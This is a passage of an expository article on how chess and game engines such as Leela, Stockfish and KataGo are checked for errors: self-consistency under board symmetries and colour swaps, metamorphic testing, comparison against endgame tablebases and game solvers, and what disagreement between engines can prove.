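Anyone who knows the rules can work out that Penrose's position is a draw, so an engine's score of 28 pawns for Black is clearly wrong. Nobody can check a score this way in an ordinary middlegame. But under the rules, some pairs of positions must have the same value, and if an engine scores the two differently, at least one score is wrong by at least half the difference. Fluri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in 600,000 positions, first with Leela and then with Stockfish. Each check uses positions connected by a relation P, such as a rotation, that implies a relation Q between their true values. The engine fails the check if its scores violate Q.

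### Four checks and how strict they are

The researchers tested four requirements:

- When a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- Playing the move that the engine recommends should barely change the evaluation.
- Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling rights should not change the evaluation.
- Swapping the colours should not change it either. White gets Black's setup and Black gets White's, and the other player is to move.

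After a move, the second score counts with its sign reversed.

Rotations and colour swaps give the clearest tests because the original and transformed boards have exactly the same value, and the engine searches both with the same number of nodes from equivalent starting points. The third check excludes pawns because they move in only one direction.

A forced move cannot change the true value, but the searches before and after it differ slightly. Each gets 400 nodes, and the second starts one ply later, so it can search one ply deeper. This hardly matters when there is only one legal move, because the first search also uses nearly all its nodes on the positions after that move.

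How the researchers read off the score matters more. They used the search's value for the best move, which averages everything the search tried after that move. Suppose the opponent has two replies to a forced move, one worth 0.3 that the search visits 300 times and one worth 0 that it visits 100 times. Before the forced move, the score averages the two replies, giving −0.225 for the player making the move. Afterwards, the score is 0.3 for the opponent, because only the better reply counts. The gap is 0.075, although the two searches agree about every position. Small gaps in this check are therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

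The check on recommended moves is the loosest. Leela may have spent only 250 of its 400 nodes on the move it recommends. After the move is played, it spends all 400 on the resulting position, so the second score is based on more search. Uncertainty also shrinks as the game nears its end. Fluri and colleagues estimate that this alone causes a drift of about 1/N when N plies remain, or 0.02 with 50 plies to go, and they do not count gaps of that size as failures.

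The recommended move could also be a mistake that really does worsen the position, but the scores would still be inconsistent. The engine's score for the original position was its value for that move, so both scores estimate the same thing, and a large gap means that at least one is badly wrong.

### How often Leela contradicted itself

Three of the checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from Caissabase, a database of master games. Each position came after move 15 and had at least ten pieces. The rotations and reflections required boards without pawns, which are rare in such games, so the researchers generated 200,000 random positions in which both sides had the same four non-pawn pieces. They transformed each board in seven ways and recorded the largest gap in score. They ran Leela in a nearly deterministic mode, so random variation does not explain the results.

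The table gives the share of positions with a gap above each threshold, on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
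| Colour swaps | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Leela was consistent most of the time, and large gaps were rare. Gaps above 0.5 appeared on about 180 of the random boards and after about 120 of the recommended moves. At a fixed draw probability, a gap of that size means a difference of more than 25 percentage points in winning chances. The rate for rotations and reflections is not directly comparable with the others, because each board had seven chances to show an inconsistency.

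In one position from a master game, Leela, playing Black, recommended moving a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move lets White force mate. The first search could presumably have reached the mate, but its 400 nodes were spread over all of Black's moves and either did not reach it or did not give it enough weight. In other examples, rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated winning chances of the player to move by up to 69 percentage points.

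The random boards are unlike any position Leela normally evaluates, and this may have raised the failure rate for rotations. This difference doesn't explain the rook move or the other failures on positions from real games.

### Why colour swaps rarely affect Leela

Leela passed the colour-swap check far more often than the others, mostly because of the format of its input. Leela Chess Zero's own description of its network gives the input as 112 planes of 8 by 8 numbers but doesn't cover the board's orientation. According to a reply in Balaz's forum thread *Input planes for neural network* (2020), the networks always train from White's perspective, and the program switches the position round when Black is to move. Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* likewise describes a board that stores "own pieces" and "opponent pieces" instead of white and black ones.

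The colour-swapped position therefore gives the network almost the same input as the original. The code of lczerolens, a separate library for working with Leela's networks, fills one plane with ones if Black is to move and with zeros if White is. The rest of the input is the same unless the records of earlier moves differ. A network can learn to give that one plane a little weight, which would explain the few remaining gaps in the scores.

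Leela's developers knew that equivalent positions could have different inputs. Release notes from 2020, quoted in *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, describe an optional training format meant to prevent this for "trivially equivalent" positions.

The low rate therefore shows very little about how well Leela evaluates chess positions. If the program made the two inputs identical, Leela would almost always pass the check, even if its scores for both positions were wrong by the same amount.

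The standard format does nothing similar for rotations or left-right reflections, so the network has to learn from examples that these leave the value unchanged. In *Randomly flip training positions* (Ttl, 2019), a Leela developer tried to address this by reflecting some training positions in which castling was no longer possible. Over 1,000 games at 800 nodes per move, the resulting network scored 47% against one trained without reflections, making it about 21 Elo weaker. Ttl points out that some positions are less likely to occur in real play when reflected. The network may therefore have used part of its capacity on positions that rarely arise. This was a single trial, but it suggests why engine developers might not want this kind of consistency if it makes the engine weaker.

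### A genetic search for larger gaps

Random sampling finds rare failures slowly, so Fluri and colleagues also searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which needs only the engine's scores, not access to the network's internals. Each position's fitness was the gap between its score and the score of the same board rotated by 180 degrees.

The search began with 1,000 random boards and ran for up to 20 generations. In each generation it did three things:

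- It selected boards with large gaps, by comparing small random groups and keeping the best.
- It paired them up and exchanged pieces between the two boards. If both sides had a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, for instance, it could swap the knights for the bishops.
- It changed each board slightly at random, for example by moving a piece to a neighbouring square or letting the other player move.

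It kept restarting with new random boards until it had examined 50,000 positions. Leela searched 1,600 nodes per evaluation, four times as many as in the main experiment.

| Method | > 0.05 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Genetic search, run 1 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Genetic search, run 2 | 8.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
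| Genetic search, run 3 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

In the first run, the genetic search found roughly 45 gaps above 0.75, compared with about 5 from random sampling. The second run did even better and found a gap above 1.0, which random sampling never did at this number of nodes. Small gaps were less common than in the random sample, perhaps because the genetic search looked at only one rotation.

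These counts may overstate the number of separate mistakes, because the algorithm builds new boards from old ones and many of the failures it finds could be variations on the same few positions. Even so, the failure rate on random positions is a poor measure of how easily someone looking for failures can find them.

### The same checks on Stockfish

Fluri and colleagues repeated the four checks with Stockfish 15.1, which could still evaluate positions with either its neural network or the older handwritten function. To match Stockfish's strength to Leela's at 400 nodes, they adjusted Stockfish's node count until the two engines scored about equally in matches of at least 1,000 games. Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes with the network and about 4.1 million with the handwritten function.

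With the network, a colour swap changed Stockfish's score by more than 0.05 in 25.0% of positions, compared with 0.4% for Leela. But the two engines' gaps are not directly comparable. Leela gives a score of exactly 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced mate. The researchers converted Stockfish's centipawns using its own formula for winning chances, which rounds a large enough advantage up to a certain win. This widens the gaps. If one board of a pair looks winning and the other looks drawn, Stockfish's scores can differ by a full 1, where Leela's might differ by 0.9. The researchers also think the results suggest that Stockfish's formula is poorly calibrated.

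Comparing the checks within each engine is safer. Leela's score changed by more than 0.05 about fifty times as often after a recommended move as after a colour swap. For Stockfish with its network, the two rates were almost the same, at 25.6% and 25.0%. Stockfish as a whole therefore lacks whatever protects Leela from colour swaps.

Different versions of Stockfish can also be compared with each other. The table gives the share of positions with a gap above 0.5.

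| Check | Network, 81,000 nodes | Handwritten, 4.1 million nodes | Handwritten, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Colour swaps | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Forced moves | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Rotations and reflections | 1.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |

At equal strength, the old handwritten function was more consistent than the network. The last column counts against the explanation that human experts had built the symmetries of chess into it. With only 81,000 nodes, the handwritten version was about as inconsistent as the network or worse, and much worse on rotated boards. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the number of nodes matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation. The equal-strength comparison also shows that two equally strong versions of an engine can contradict themselves at quite different rates.

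### Testing Stockfish at a depth of ten plies

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023) applied it to Stockfish 15 with more than 40,000 positions. They found non-negligible deviations for every relation they tested, and showed that their tool also works on Komodo, Houdini and Gull.

Their relations overlap with those of Fluri and colleagues. They swapped the colours, reflected pawnless boards along a diagonal, and compared scores after the recommended move. They also reflected boards left to right, which is valid even with pawns if neither side can castle.

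Another relation replaces a rook or bishop with a queen, which should not lower the score for the side that gets the queen, though there are exceptions. Suppose White has a king on c6 and a rook on b6, and Black has only a king on a8, with Black to move. Black's only move is to a7, and White wins. If the rook is a queen instead, Black is not in check but has no legal move, so the game is drawn by stalemate. Such exceptions must be rare, and this relation produced very few violations.

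Méndez and colleagues allowed for small differences in two ways. For scores *x* and *y* in centipawns, a pair passes if either of these holds:

|x − y| / (|x| + |y|) ≤ δ  or  |x − y| ≤ ε

The first condition excludes differences that are small relative to the scores. Scores of 1,000 and 1,100 differ by 100 centipawns, but the ratio is only 0.05, and both mean an easy win. Scores of 50 and 150 also differ by 100 centipawns, but the ratio is 0.5, and a score of 50 means a slight edge while 150 means a comfortable advantage.

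The tests ran at a depth of only 10 plies. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated them to find out how much the depth and the choice of positions had affected the results. They interviewed four titled players, including two grandmasters, who all considered depth 10 too low for any purpose. One called 30 "really the minimum" for preparing games. The original tests also used many random positions, as well as endgames and mating problems.

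The replication confirmed the earlier results when it used the original positions and depth. After a colour swap, 30.9% of pairs failed the strictest thresholds (δ = 0.05 and ε = 10), and 10.5% failed the loosest (δ = 0.5 and ε = 100).

### Greater depth and real positions

Most of the failures on the original set of positions did not disappear at greater depth, although Martin and colleagues had expected them to. When they raised the depth to 15 or 20 plies, the failure rate for colour swaps rose by about 7 percentage points on average across the thresholds, while the rate for left-right reflections fell by about 2.

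Real positions behaved differently. Of the about 600 in the original set, only about 1% failed the loosest thresholds after a colour swap at depth 10, although more failed the strict ones. At depth 20, their failure rate was on average 7.7 percentage points lower than in the original experiment.

The researchers then collected 21,000 positions from moves 10, 20, 30 and 40 of Lichess games, whose players ranged from amateurs to leading grandmasters. At depth 20, an average of 3.4% of these positions failed after a left-right reflection. The failure rate was close to zero when the allowance was more than 30 centipawns. Stockfish 16 gave similar results, with somewhat fewer failures than version 15.

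Stockfish also searched 200 real positions for up to 15 minutes each. For each position, the difference between the two scores stayed within the thresholds beyond some search depth.

That depth is hard to know in advance, as one of their own examples shows. In a position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish 15 gave +0.66 at depth 20, and −2.17 after a colour swap. Positive scores here mean White is ahead, whoever is to move. Swapping the colours turns White's advantage into Black's, so the second score should have been −0.66. The two scores differ in size by 1.51 pawns, which is the difference between a slight edge and a decisive advantage.

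At medium thresholds (δ = 0.25 and ε = 25), this pair passed at every depth from 12 to 19. It failed at 20, passed at 21, failed at 22, and became stable only from depth 25. A tester who stopped at depth 19, after eight consecutive passes, could reasonably have concluded that the result was settled.

### How the order of moves changes a score

Martin and colleagues looked for the cause in Stockfish's source code. Stockfish lists the legal moves in each position. Early in a search, it has little basis for preferring one move to another, so the order of the list partly determines which moves it examines first. Reflecting the board or swapping the colours changes this order.

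In pure alpha-beta search, the order in which moves are tried would affect only the speed. But as a programmer points out in the forum thread *strange : evaluation differs with colors reversed*, an engine that searches some moves less deeply than others will search them to different depths if it tries them in a different order, and so get different results. A strong reply that comes early on one board may come late on the other and get a shallower search.

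To test the explanation, the researchers changed Stockfish's code to generate corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. They counted a difference as explained if it then fell to exactly zero. For colour swaps at depth 10, move order explained 95% of the differences on random positions and 64% of those on the Lichess positions.

At depth 20, move order explained only 10% of the discrepancies in one set and 5% in the other. Also counting cases where the remaining difference is less than 0.4 pawns raises the share to about half in both sets. The paper's general claim that move order explains most of the discrepancies therefore fits depth 10 much better than the depths at which people use Stockfish.

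Stored scores may cause some of the remaining difference. The engine keeps them in a table of limited size and uses a numerical code computed from each position to decide where its score goes. A mirrored position has a different code, so different scores overwrite one another. In the forum thread *Position flipping*, one engine author warned that a search and its mirror image would match only with this table switched off. The experiment changed the order of the legal moves but apparently not the codes, and a deeper search uses the table more. Nobody seems to have tested whether this explains the difference.

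The largest gaps came from missed mates. In more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess ones, Stockfish found a forced mate on one board but not on the other. With the same move order on both boards, about 45% of these gaps on random positions and 60% on Lichess positions fell below 0.4 pawns. The researchers could not explain the rest, about 2% of the random positions and 0.2% of the Lichess ones. The examples they checked by hand tended to have very high scores, so in many of them the side that missed the mate was probably winning anyway.

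### A feature or a fault?

Martin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are "a feature, not a bug". The code does what its developers intended. A patch could make the order of moves the same for equivalent boards, but it would take extra computing time without improving the engine's play. The researchers call metamorphic testing "not yet an effective technique" for finding real faults in Stockfish.

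Engine programmers have long made a similar distinction between evaluation and search. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a bug-free evaluation should give a position the same score after a colour swap, while search results may differ because of move ordering. The older engine Crafty came with a test of this, preserved in Debian's *evtest.c*, which scores a position and its mirrored and colour-swapped versions and checks that the scores are identical. Its comments say the test catches errors that are otherwise hard to spot. In the thread *Position flipping*, one author reports finding three more bugs in an evaluation function after flipping 17,000 positions, but a Stockfish developer planned to remove the flipping code, having found no use for it in years.

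By this standard, much of what Méndez and colleagues found is normal search behaviour. Leela's failures on rotated boards are harder to excuse because they probably begin in the network's evaluation. A programmer who had written that evaluation function by hand would have called them bugs.

But the standard concerns what programmers should fix, and a score can be wrong even without a bug. The two boards in the Carlsen example have the same value, so their different scores can't both be right, even though the order of moves explains the difference. Mathieu Acher, one of the replication's four authors, seems to feel this tension. In his post *Metamorphic Testing, Reproducibility, and a Curious Chess Engine Mystery*, he writes of this pair, "This shouldn't happen", but a few paragraphs later he calls such discrepancies a natural consequence of how engines search.

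The proposed patch would make Stockfish try the moves in the same order on both boards, so the scores would match. They would not necessarily be more accurate, because both searches could miss the same reply. In that case, the patch would hide the error without correcting it, much as Leela's input format hides any mistake that is the same for both colours.

Many failures on random boards may be differences between two easily winning scores, which have no practical importance. On real positions at depth 20, most differences are tiny, with a median of 0.06 pawns after a colour swap. The replication gives good reason to reject the idea that Stockfish is full of serious faults, and to distrust any failure rate reported without a search depth. It also concludes that there is no evidence of discrepancies in realistic positions at large depths, but the Carlsen position is realistic, and so are the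 Lichess positions in which Stockfish found a mate on only one of two equivalent boards. That conclusion is supported only if depth 20 does not count as large.

The contradictions can be useful to someone analysing a game. Scoring a position again with the colours swapped only doubles the computing time, and a large gap between the two scores is a sign that the search has not settled. In the Carlsen position at depth 20, this check would have shown that at least one of the scores was off by 75 centipawns or more.

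## Errors measured against solved endgames

Chess endings with few pieces allow a direct check of an engine's scores, because a tablebase gives the exact result of every such position. Comparing the scores only with each other cannot show which of them is wrong.

### How a tablebase works

A program builds a tablebase by working backwards from checkmate. It lists every legal position with a given set of pieces, such as king and queen against king, and marks those in which the player to move is in checkmate as losses in 0 plies. Then it repeats two steps:

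- If some move leads to a position marked as a loss for the opponent, the position is a win, one ply longer.
- If every move leads to a position marked as a win for the opponent, the position is a loss, one ply longer than the slowest of those wins.

Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, and Black, to move, has a king on c8. Black can only go to b8 or d8, and White mates on the next move either way. Those two positions are wins for White in 1 ply, so the program marks this one as a loss for Black in 2 ply. When it can mark no more positions, the rest are draws. Captures and promotions lead to other sets of pieces, whose tables the program must build first.

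A table stores each position's result (win, draw or loss) and usually a distance, which may be the number of plies to mate or, in the widely used Syzygy tables, to the next winning capture or pawn move. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* explains that playing by the second measure can look odd to a human but preserves the correct result under the fifty-move rule. The Syzygy tables have covered all positions with up to seven pieces, kings included, since 2018. Eight pieces are still too many for a complete set. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set of 63 tebibytes, which holds only about 1.3% of eight-piece positions but perhaps half of those that arise in real games.

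With exact results, one can define a mistake as a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. This ignores how long a win takes, so an engine that shuffles its pieces in a won position, as Rybka did with king and rook against king, may never make a mistake by this definition and still fail to win.

### Leela in three- and four-piece endings

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, had Leela choose one move in each of 20.7 million positions from three endings with three pieces and six with four. They left out positions in which every legal move leads to the same result.

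*On the Road to Perfection* compared two networks from the same training run. The weak one had received only 60 updates since random play and had a self-play rating of 1717. The strong one, rated 3062, was the best the run had produced by May 2021. The table shows the number of mistakes in four-piece endings, where each side has a king and the piece named. The figures for 1,600 nodes come from Haque's 2021 thesis of the same title.

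| Ending | Positions | Weak, no search | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 nodes | Strong, 1,600 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
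| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 | 0 |

Without search, the weak network made mistakes in 10% of these positions and the strong one in 0.23%. Searching 400 nodes cut the strong network's error rate to about one in 29,000, and searching 1,600 cut it to one in 232,000. Search could not make up for poor training, since the weak network with 1,600 nodes still made mistakes more often (0.39%) than the strong one without search. In three-piece positions, the strong network made five mistakes without search and none with 400 nodes.

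Pawn against pawn was the worst ending for the strong network, with or without search. The result there often depends on which side promotes first, and a single king move many plies earlier can change that. In queen against rook, only about 3% of positions were draws, but without search the strong network lost 2% of those.

The researchers also sorted positions by "decision depth", which is the number of plies to mate in a won position and, in a drawn one, the number of plies the player could hold out after the most stubborn losing move. Without search, the network made some mistakes even at very low depths, and its error rate was highest at depths with few positions in the tablebase. In queen against rook, searching 400 nodes removed all the low-depth mistakes, but a few remained in two other endings.

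A distant mate isn't always hard to play for. Haque also tested queen and rook against queen. In the position with the longest win, which takes 131 plies, the strong network chose a winning first move without search.

### When search overturns a correct move

At 1,600 nodes, 89 mistakes remained in the four-piece endings. In 19 of them, the policy network's first choice was correct, but searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 nodes all replaced it with a mistake.

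In one of these positions, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by pushing the pawn to d4 but only draws by moving the king to b3. The policy network gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, 35.6% against 34.8%, but the value network scored the king move higher, at 0.15 against 0.11.

After the pawn move, both sides promote. White then gives three checks with the new queen, and the last, at ply 15, wins Black's queen. The value network scores the winning line close to a draw until near the end, when the score jumps above 0.99. The search needed about 2,200 nodes before these high scores showed up in its average, and it played the pawn move only from 2,700 nodes onwards.

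The policy network has less influence on the search as visits accumulate, so the choice of move eventually depends on each move's average value. If the value network scores most of the positions after a move incorrectly, extra visits repeat the error until the search reaches positions the network scores correctly.

The search can take a long time to settle on a winning move. In an example with queen and rook against queen, the policy network picked a winning rook move, and the search kept it for the first 36 nodes. The search then switched between drawing king moves until about 80,000 nodes, when it settled on a different winning move.

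That ending was much harder for Leela overall. In a random sample of about 831,000 positions, the strong network made mistakes in 1.86% of them without search, 0.086% with 400 nodes and 0.028% with 1,600. The last figure is more than 60 times the average for four pieces. Haque concludes that performance gets worse as pieces are added, but a single ending, picked partly for its difficulty, is weak evidence of how fast it declines.

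### Stockfish compared with Leela

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested the two engines on 17 endings with three to five pieces, using a 1% sample of the five-piece positions. Most of their tests used the networks without search. Error rates differed widely between endings, but overall Stockfish made a mistake in 1.5% of won positions and 1.7% of drawn ones, compared with 1.3% and 1.1% for Leela.

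| Ending | Correct result | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | Win | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Rook against pawn | Win | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Queen against rook | Draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Draw | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | Draw | 0.5% | 3.4% |

Leela did better in most of the four-piece endings, and Stockfish in most of those with three or five pieces. Some of Stockfish's mistakes look strange to a human. In won positions with queen and rook against pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions Stockfish misplayed, but in only about 58% of those it played correctly. A human would normally take the pawn. Stockfish misplayed only about one in 390 of the won positions in this ending.

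These numbers are a poor guide to which engine is better at endgames. Stockfish has no policy network, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers got a move from its evaluation network alone. They also set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest they could select for Stockfish. If they did this with Stockfish's option for limiting its strength, that option may have introduced some of the mistakes by design. Leela's error rates for the same endings were also several times higher than in the earlier study. For rook against rook, the rate was 0.34%, compared with 0.01%.

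The researchers repeated four of the tests with 400 nodes per move. Both engines made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish. But 400 nodes is very few for Stockfish, which needs far more nodes than Leela to play equally well.

### Why the rates don't carry over to full games

Endings with so few pieces are probably rare in self-play because most games are decided earlier, so the network may make mistakes in them mainly from having few training examples. The high error rates at uncommon decision depths fit this explanation, but Haque measured how common each depth is in the tablebase and left counting them in the training games to future work. The tests also give every legal position equal weight, including many that sensible play would never reach. Middlegame positions are much more common in training but also much more complicated, so the error rate there could be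 lower or higher.

Engines also often play with tablebases attached. Once few enough pieces remain, the search looks up the exact result instead of relying on the network's evaluation. Stockfish seems to play almost as well without tablebases. In Ajedrecista's thread *Tablebase suggestion*, another user reports 50,000 fast games between Stockfish with six-piece tables and Stockfish without them. The version with tables finished 1.3 Elo ahead, within the margin of error of 1.5. This is only one informal test, but it suggests that modern engines rarely lose games because of endgame mistakes.

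### Exact solutions in Go

Nobody can build tablebases for Go in the same way, because the board fills up during play. But some late positions split into separate local fights, and a solver can work out each fight and combine the results. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 published endgame problems in which White moves first and can win by half a point.

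KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of the problems without search and in 74% with 100 visits. In an easier set of 126 positions, taken from games in which the solver played both sides, it scored 94% and 98%. Husna and Müller then had KataGo play the solver from these positions, with 500 visits per move, and KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games.

Many errors involved long corridors of empty points where moves differ only slightly in value, and KataGo often preferred a simple capture worth a little less. In one problem, it gave the only winning move less than a 40% chance of winning. The error rates are far higher than Leela's in chess, but mathematicians composed these problems to be difficult, and many have only one or two winning moves.

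### Connect Four and Chomp

Simpler games can be solved from the first move, so researchers can check every move an engine makes. Husna and Müller recall that when researchers solved awari, a board game played with seeds and pits, they found that two top programs thought to be nearly perfect had played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained small AlphaZero-style agents on two such games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and try to line up four. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

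For Chomp, the solver gives each position *s* a Grundy number:

g(s) = the smallest non-negative integer that is not the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move

For instance, if the possible moves lead to positions numbered 0, 1 and 3, the current position is numbered 2. A position numbered 0 is lost for the player to move, and any other position is won. The winning strategy is to always leave the opponent at 0.

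The researchers trained each type of agent three times and checked 60 games that it played against itself. The table shows how often its moves matched the solver's, and how many games it played without a mismatch. For the agents "with solver labels", training also pushed the policy network towards the solver's best moves. The search and the rest of the training stayed the same.

| Game | Standard: matching moves | Standard: perfect games | With solver labels: matching moves | With solver labels: perfect games |
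|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

In Chomp, the standard agents made an error on the first move of every game. In Connect Four, they usually made one within the first two or three plies. The Connect Four solver ranks faster wins above slower ones and slower losses above faster ones, so some moves that differed from the solver's didn't change the result.

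In the games the paper shows, the standard agents played perfectly on square Chomp boards, and their moves exactly match a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. No similarly simple strategy is known for rectangular boards in general.

Solver labels greatly improved the network's play in Chomp, so it could evidently represent much better play than it had learned from self-play. Even so, the agents that played 60 perfect games on the 10 × 11 board matched the solver in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. They had learned the positions that come up in good games but had not learned a general rule for winning. Solver labels are also unavailable for full chess and Go, because neither game has a solver.

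Kong and colleagues suggest that self-play causes some of the errors. In Connect Four, the standard agents won from 14% of the positions the solver classed as lost, because the other side also made mistakes. Training on such games pushes the value network to rate lost positions as won. This can't be the whole explanation, because the standard agents did worse in Chomp but won from only 3–4% of the lost positions there.

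The training runs were also very small, with 7,000 games for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four, compared with more than 106 million for KataGo. The paper calls the agents strong but gives no results against humans or other programs. It shows that this amount of self-play did not produce perfect play, but longer training might have brought the agents much closer to it.

### Why Nim is hard to learn

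Some exact rules may be hard to learn even with much more training. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the player to move can force a win. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 give 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player to move is losing. Removing a single object from any heap makes the position a win for the next player.

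A network that ignores one heap can't determine whether the columns are even. Learning part of the rule therefore earns little reward, which makes gradual improvement hard. Kong and colleagues cite work by Zhou and Riis, who argue that this kind of pattern, in which the result depends on the whole position, is hard to find through self-play.

Riis proposed showing the network several recent positions instead of one, since comparing consecutive positions in Nim shows how a single heap has changed. Kong and colleagues tried this in Chomp with the last three positions. The agents matched the solver on only 48% of moves on the smaller board and 46% on the larger one, no better than with a single position. The researchers think the extra positions didn't help because a move in Chomp can change many rows at once, so a short history doesn't reveal a simple pattern as it does in Nim.

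## Disagreement between top chess engines

Tablebases and solvers cover only a small part of chess. Elsewhere, the usual way to check an engine's score is to compare it with another engine's. If Stockfish and Leela score the same position differently, and both scores estimate the same thing on the same scale, then at least one score is wrong by at least half the difference. The same bound applies when a single engine gives inconsistent scores.

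Suppose Stockfish gives White a 70% chance of winning and Leela gives White 30%. The estimates are 40 percentage points apart, so at least one is off by 20 points or more. Under perfect play, White either wins or doesn't, so the true chance is 100% or 0% and one engine is off by 70 points.

An engine's win probability is usually a forecast of games at its own level. Stockfish playing itself might win a long endgame that Leela playing itself would only draw. A high score from Stockfish and a low one from Leela could then both be good forecasts, because they are about different games, though they couldn't both be right about perfect play.

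### Why raw centipawns mislead

Engines usually display pawns or centipawns, not probabilities. Stockfish has tied +1 to a 50% chance of winning since version 15.1. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records a recent refit of the model behind this scale. With about three-quarters of the starting material on the board, a score of *s* pawns corresponds to

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − s)/0.199))

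The chance of losing follows from the same formula with −*s* in place of *s*, and the remaining games are draws.

| Stockfish's score | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| +1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% | <0.1% |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | <0.1% |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | <0.1% |

Going from 0.5 to 1.5 adds 85 percentage points to the winning chances, while going from 2 to 6 adds less than one.

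Leela's formula for centipawns has changed over time. In a game from the 2019 championship final, Leela showed +2.25 when Stockfish showed +0.42. Leela Chess Zero's *leela booms stockfish and tcec* (2019) warned against comparing the two numbers, because a +3 from Leela meant a much lower chance of winning than a +3 from Stockfish. Under Leela's formula at the time, +2.25 meant an expected score of about 71%, counting a draw as half a win.

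Even win probabilities can mislead if the engines assign different probabilities to a draw. A sample output in Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives a score of +0.33 and a 39.5% chance of winning, 32.4% of drawing and 28.1% of losing. In Stockfish's 2026 model, +0.33 means a 3% chance of winning and a 97% chance of drawing. Yet the expected scores are close, at 56% and 52%. The engines are from different years, but the example shows why expected scores are usually safer to compare than win probabilities.

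Leela has since added an optional score, WDL_mu, on which +1.00 also means a 50% chance of winning. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), this made the two engines' scores directly comparable. The score is accurate only if the user enters the draw rate that their network gives for the starting position, which was about 58% for the strong networks of the time.

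Websites also use their own formulas to convert evaluations into percentages. The forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* quotes a Lichess formula that converts +1.00 to 59%, while Stockfish's convention implies an expected score of about 75% for the same evaluation. The Lichess figure is lower because it describes games between humans, who lose their advantage more often.

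### How little agreement can prove

Suppose two engines each classify a million positions by whether White is winning, and each is wrong in 1% of them. Both would be wrong in about 100 positions (1% of 1%) if their errors were independent, but in 9,000 if they shared 90% of their errors.

| | Independent errors | 90% shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 980,100 | 989,000 |
| Exactly one wrong | 19,800 | 2,000 |
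| Both wrong | 100 | 9,000 |
| Chance of error when they agree | 0.01% | 0.9% |

Agreement between engines makes a mistake about a hundred times less likely if their errors are independent, but barely changes the chance of a mistake if their errors are mostly shared.

Disagreement, by contrast, is equally reliable evidence of an error in both columns, since one engine is wrong in every position where they disagree. But comparing the engines exposes 99% of each engine's errors in the first column and only 10% in the second.

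A low rate of disagreement therefore sets a minimum for the engines' combined error rate, but no maximum. The engines in the second column disagree in 0.2% of positions, so their error rates must add up to at least 0.2%. Two engines that each made independent errors in only 0.1% of positions would disagree that often.

### Leela's data in Stockfish's networks

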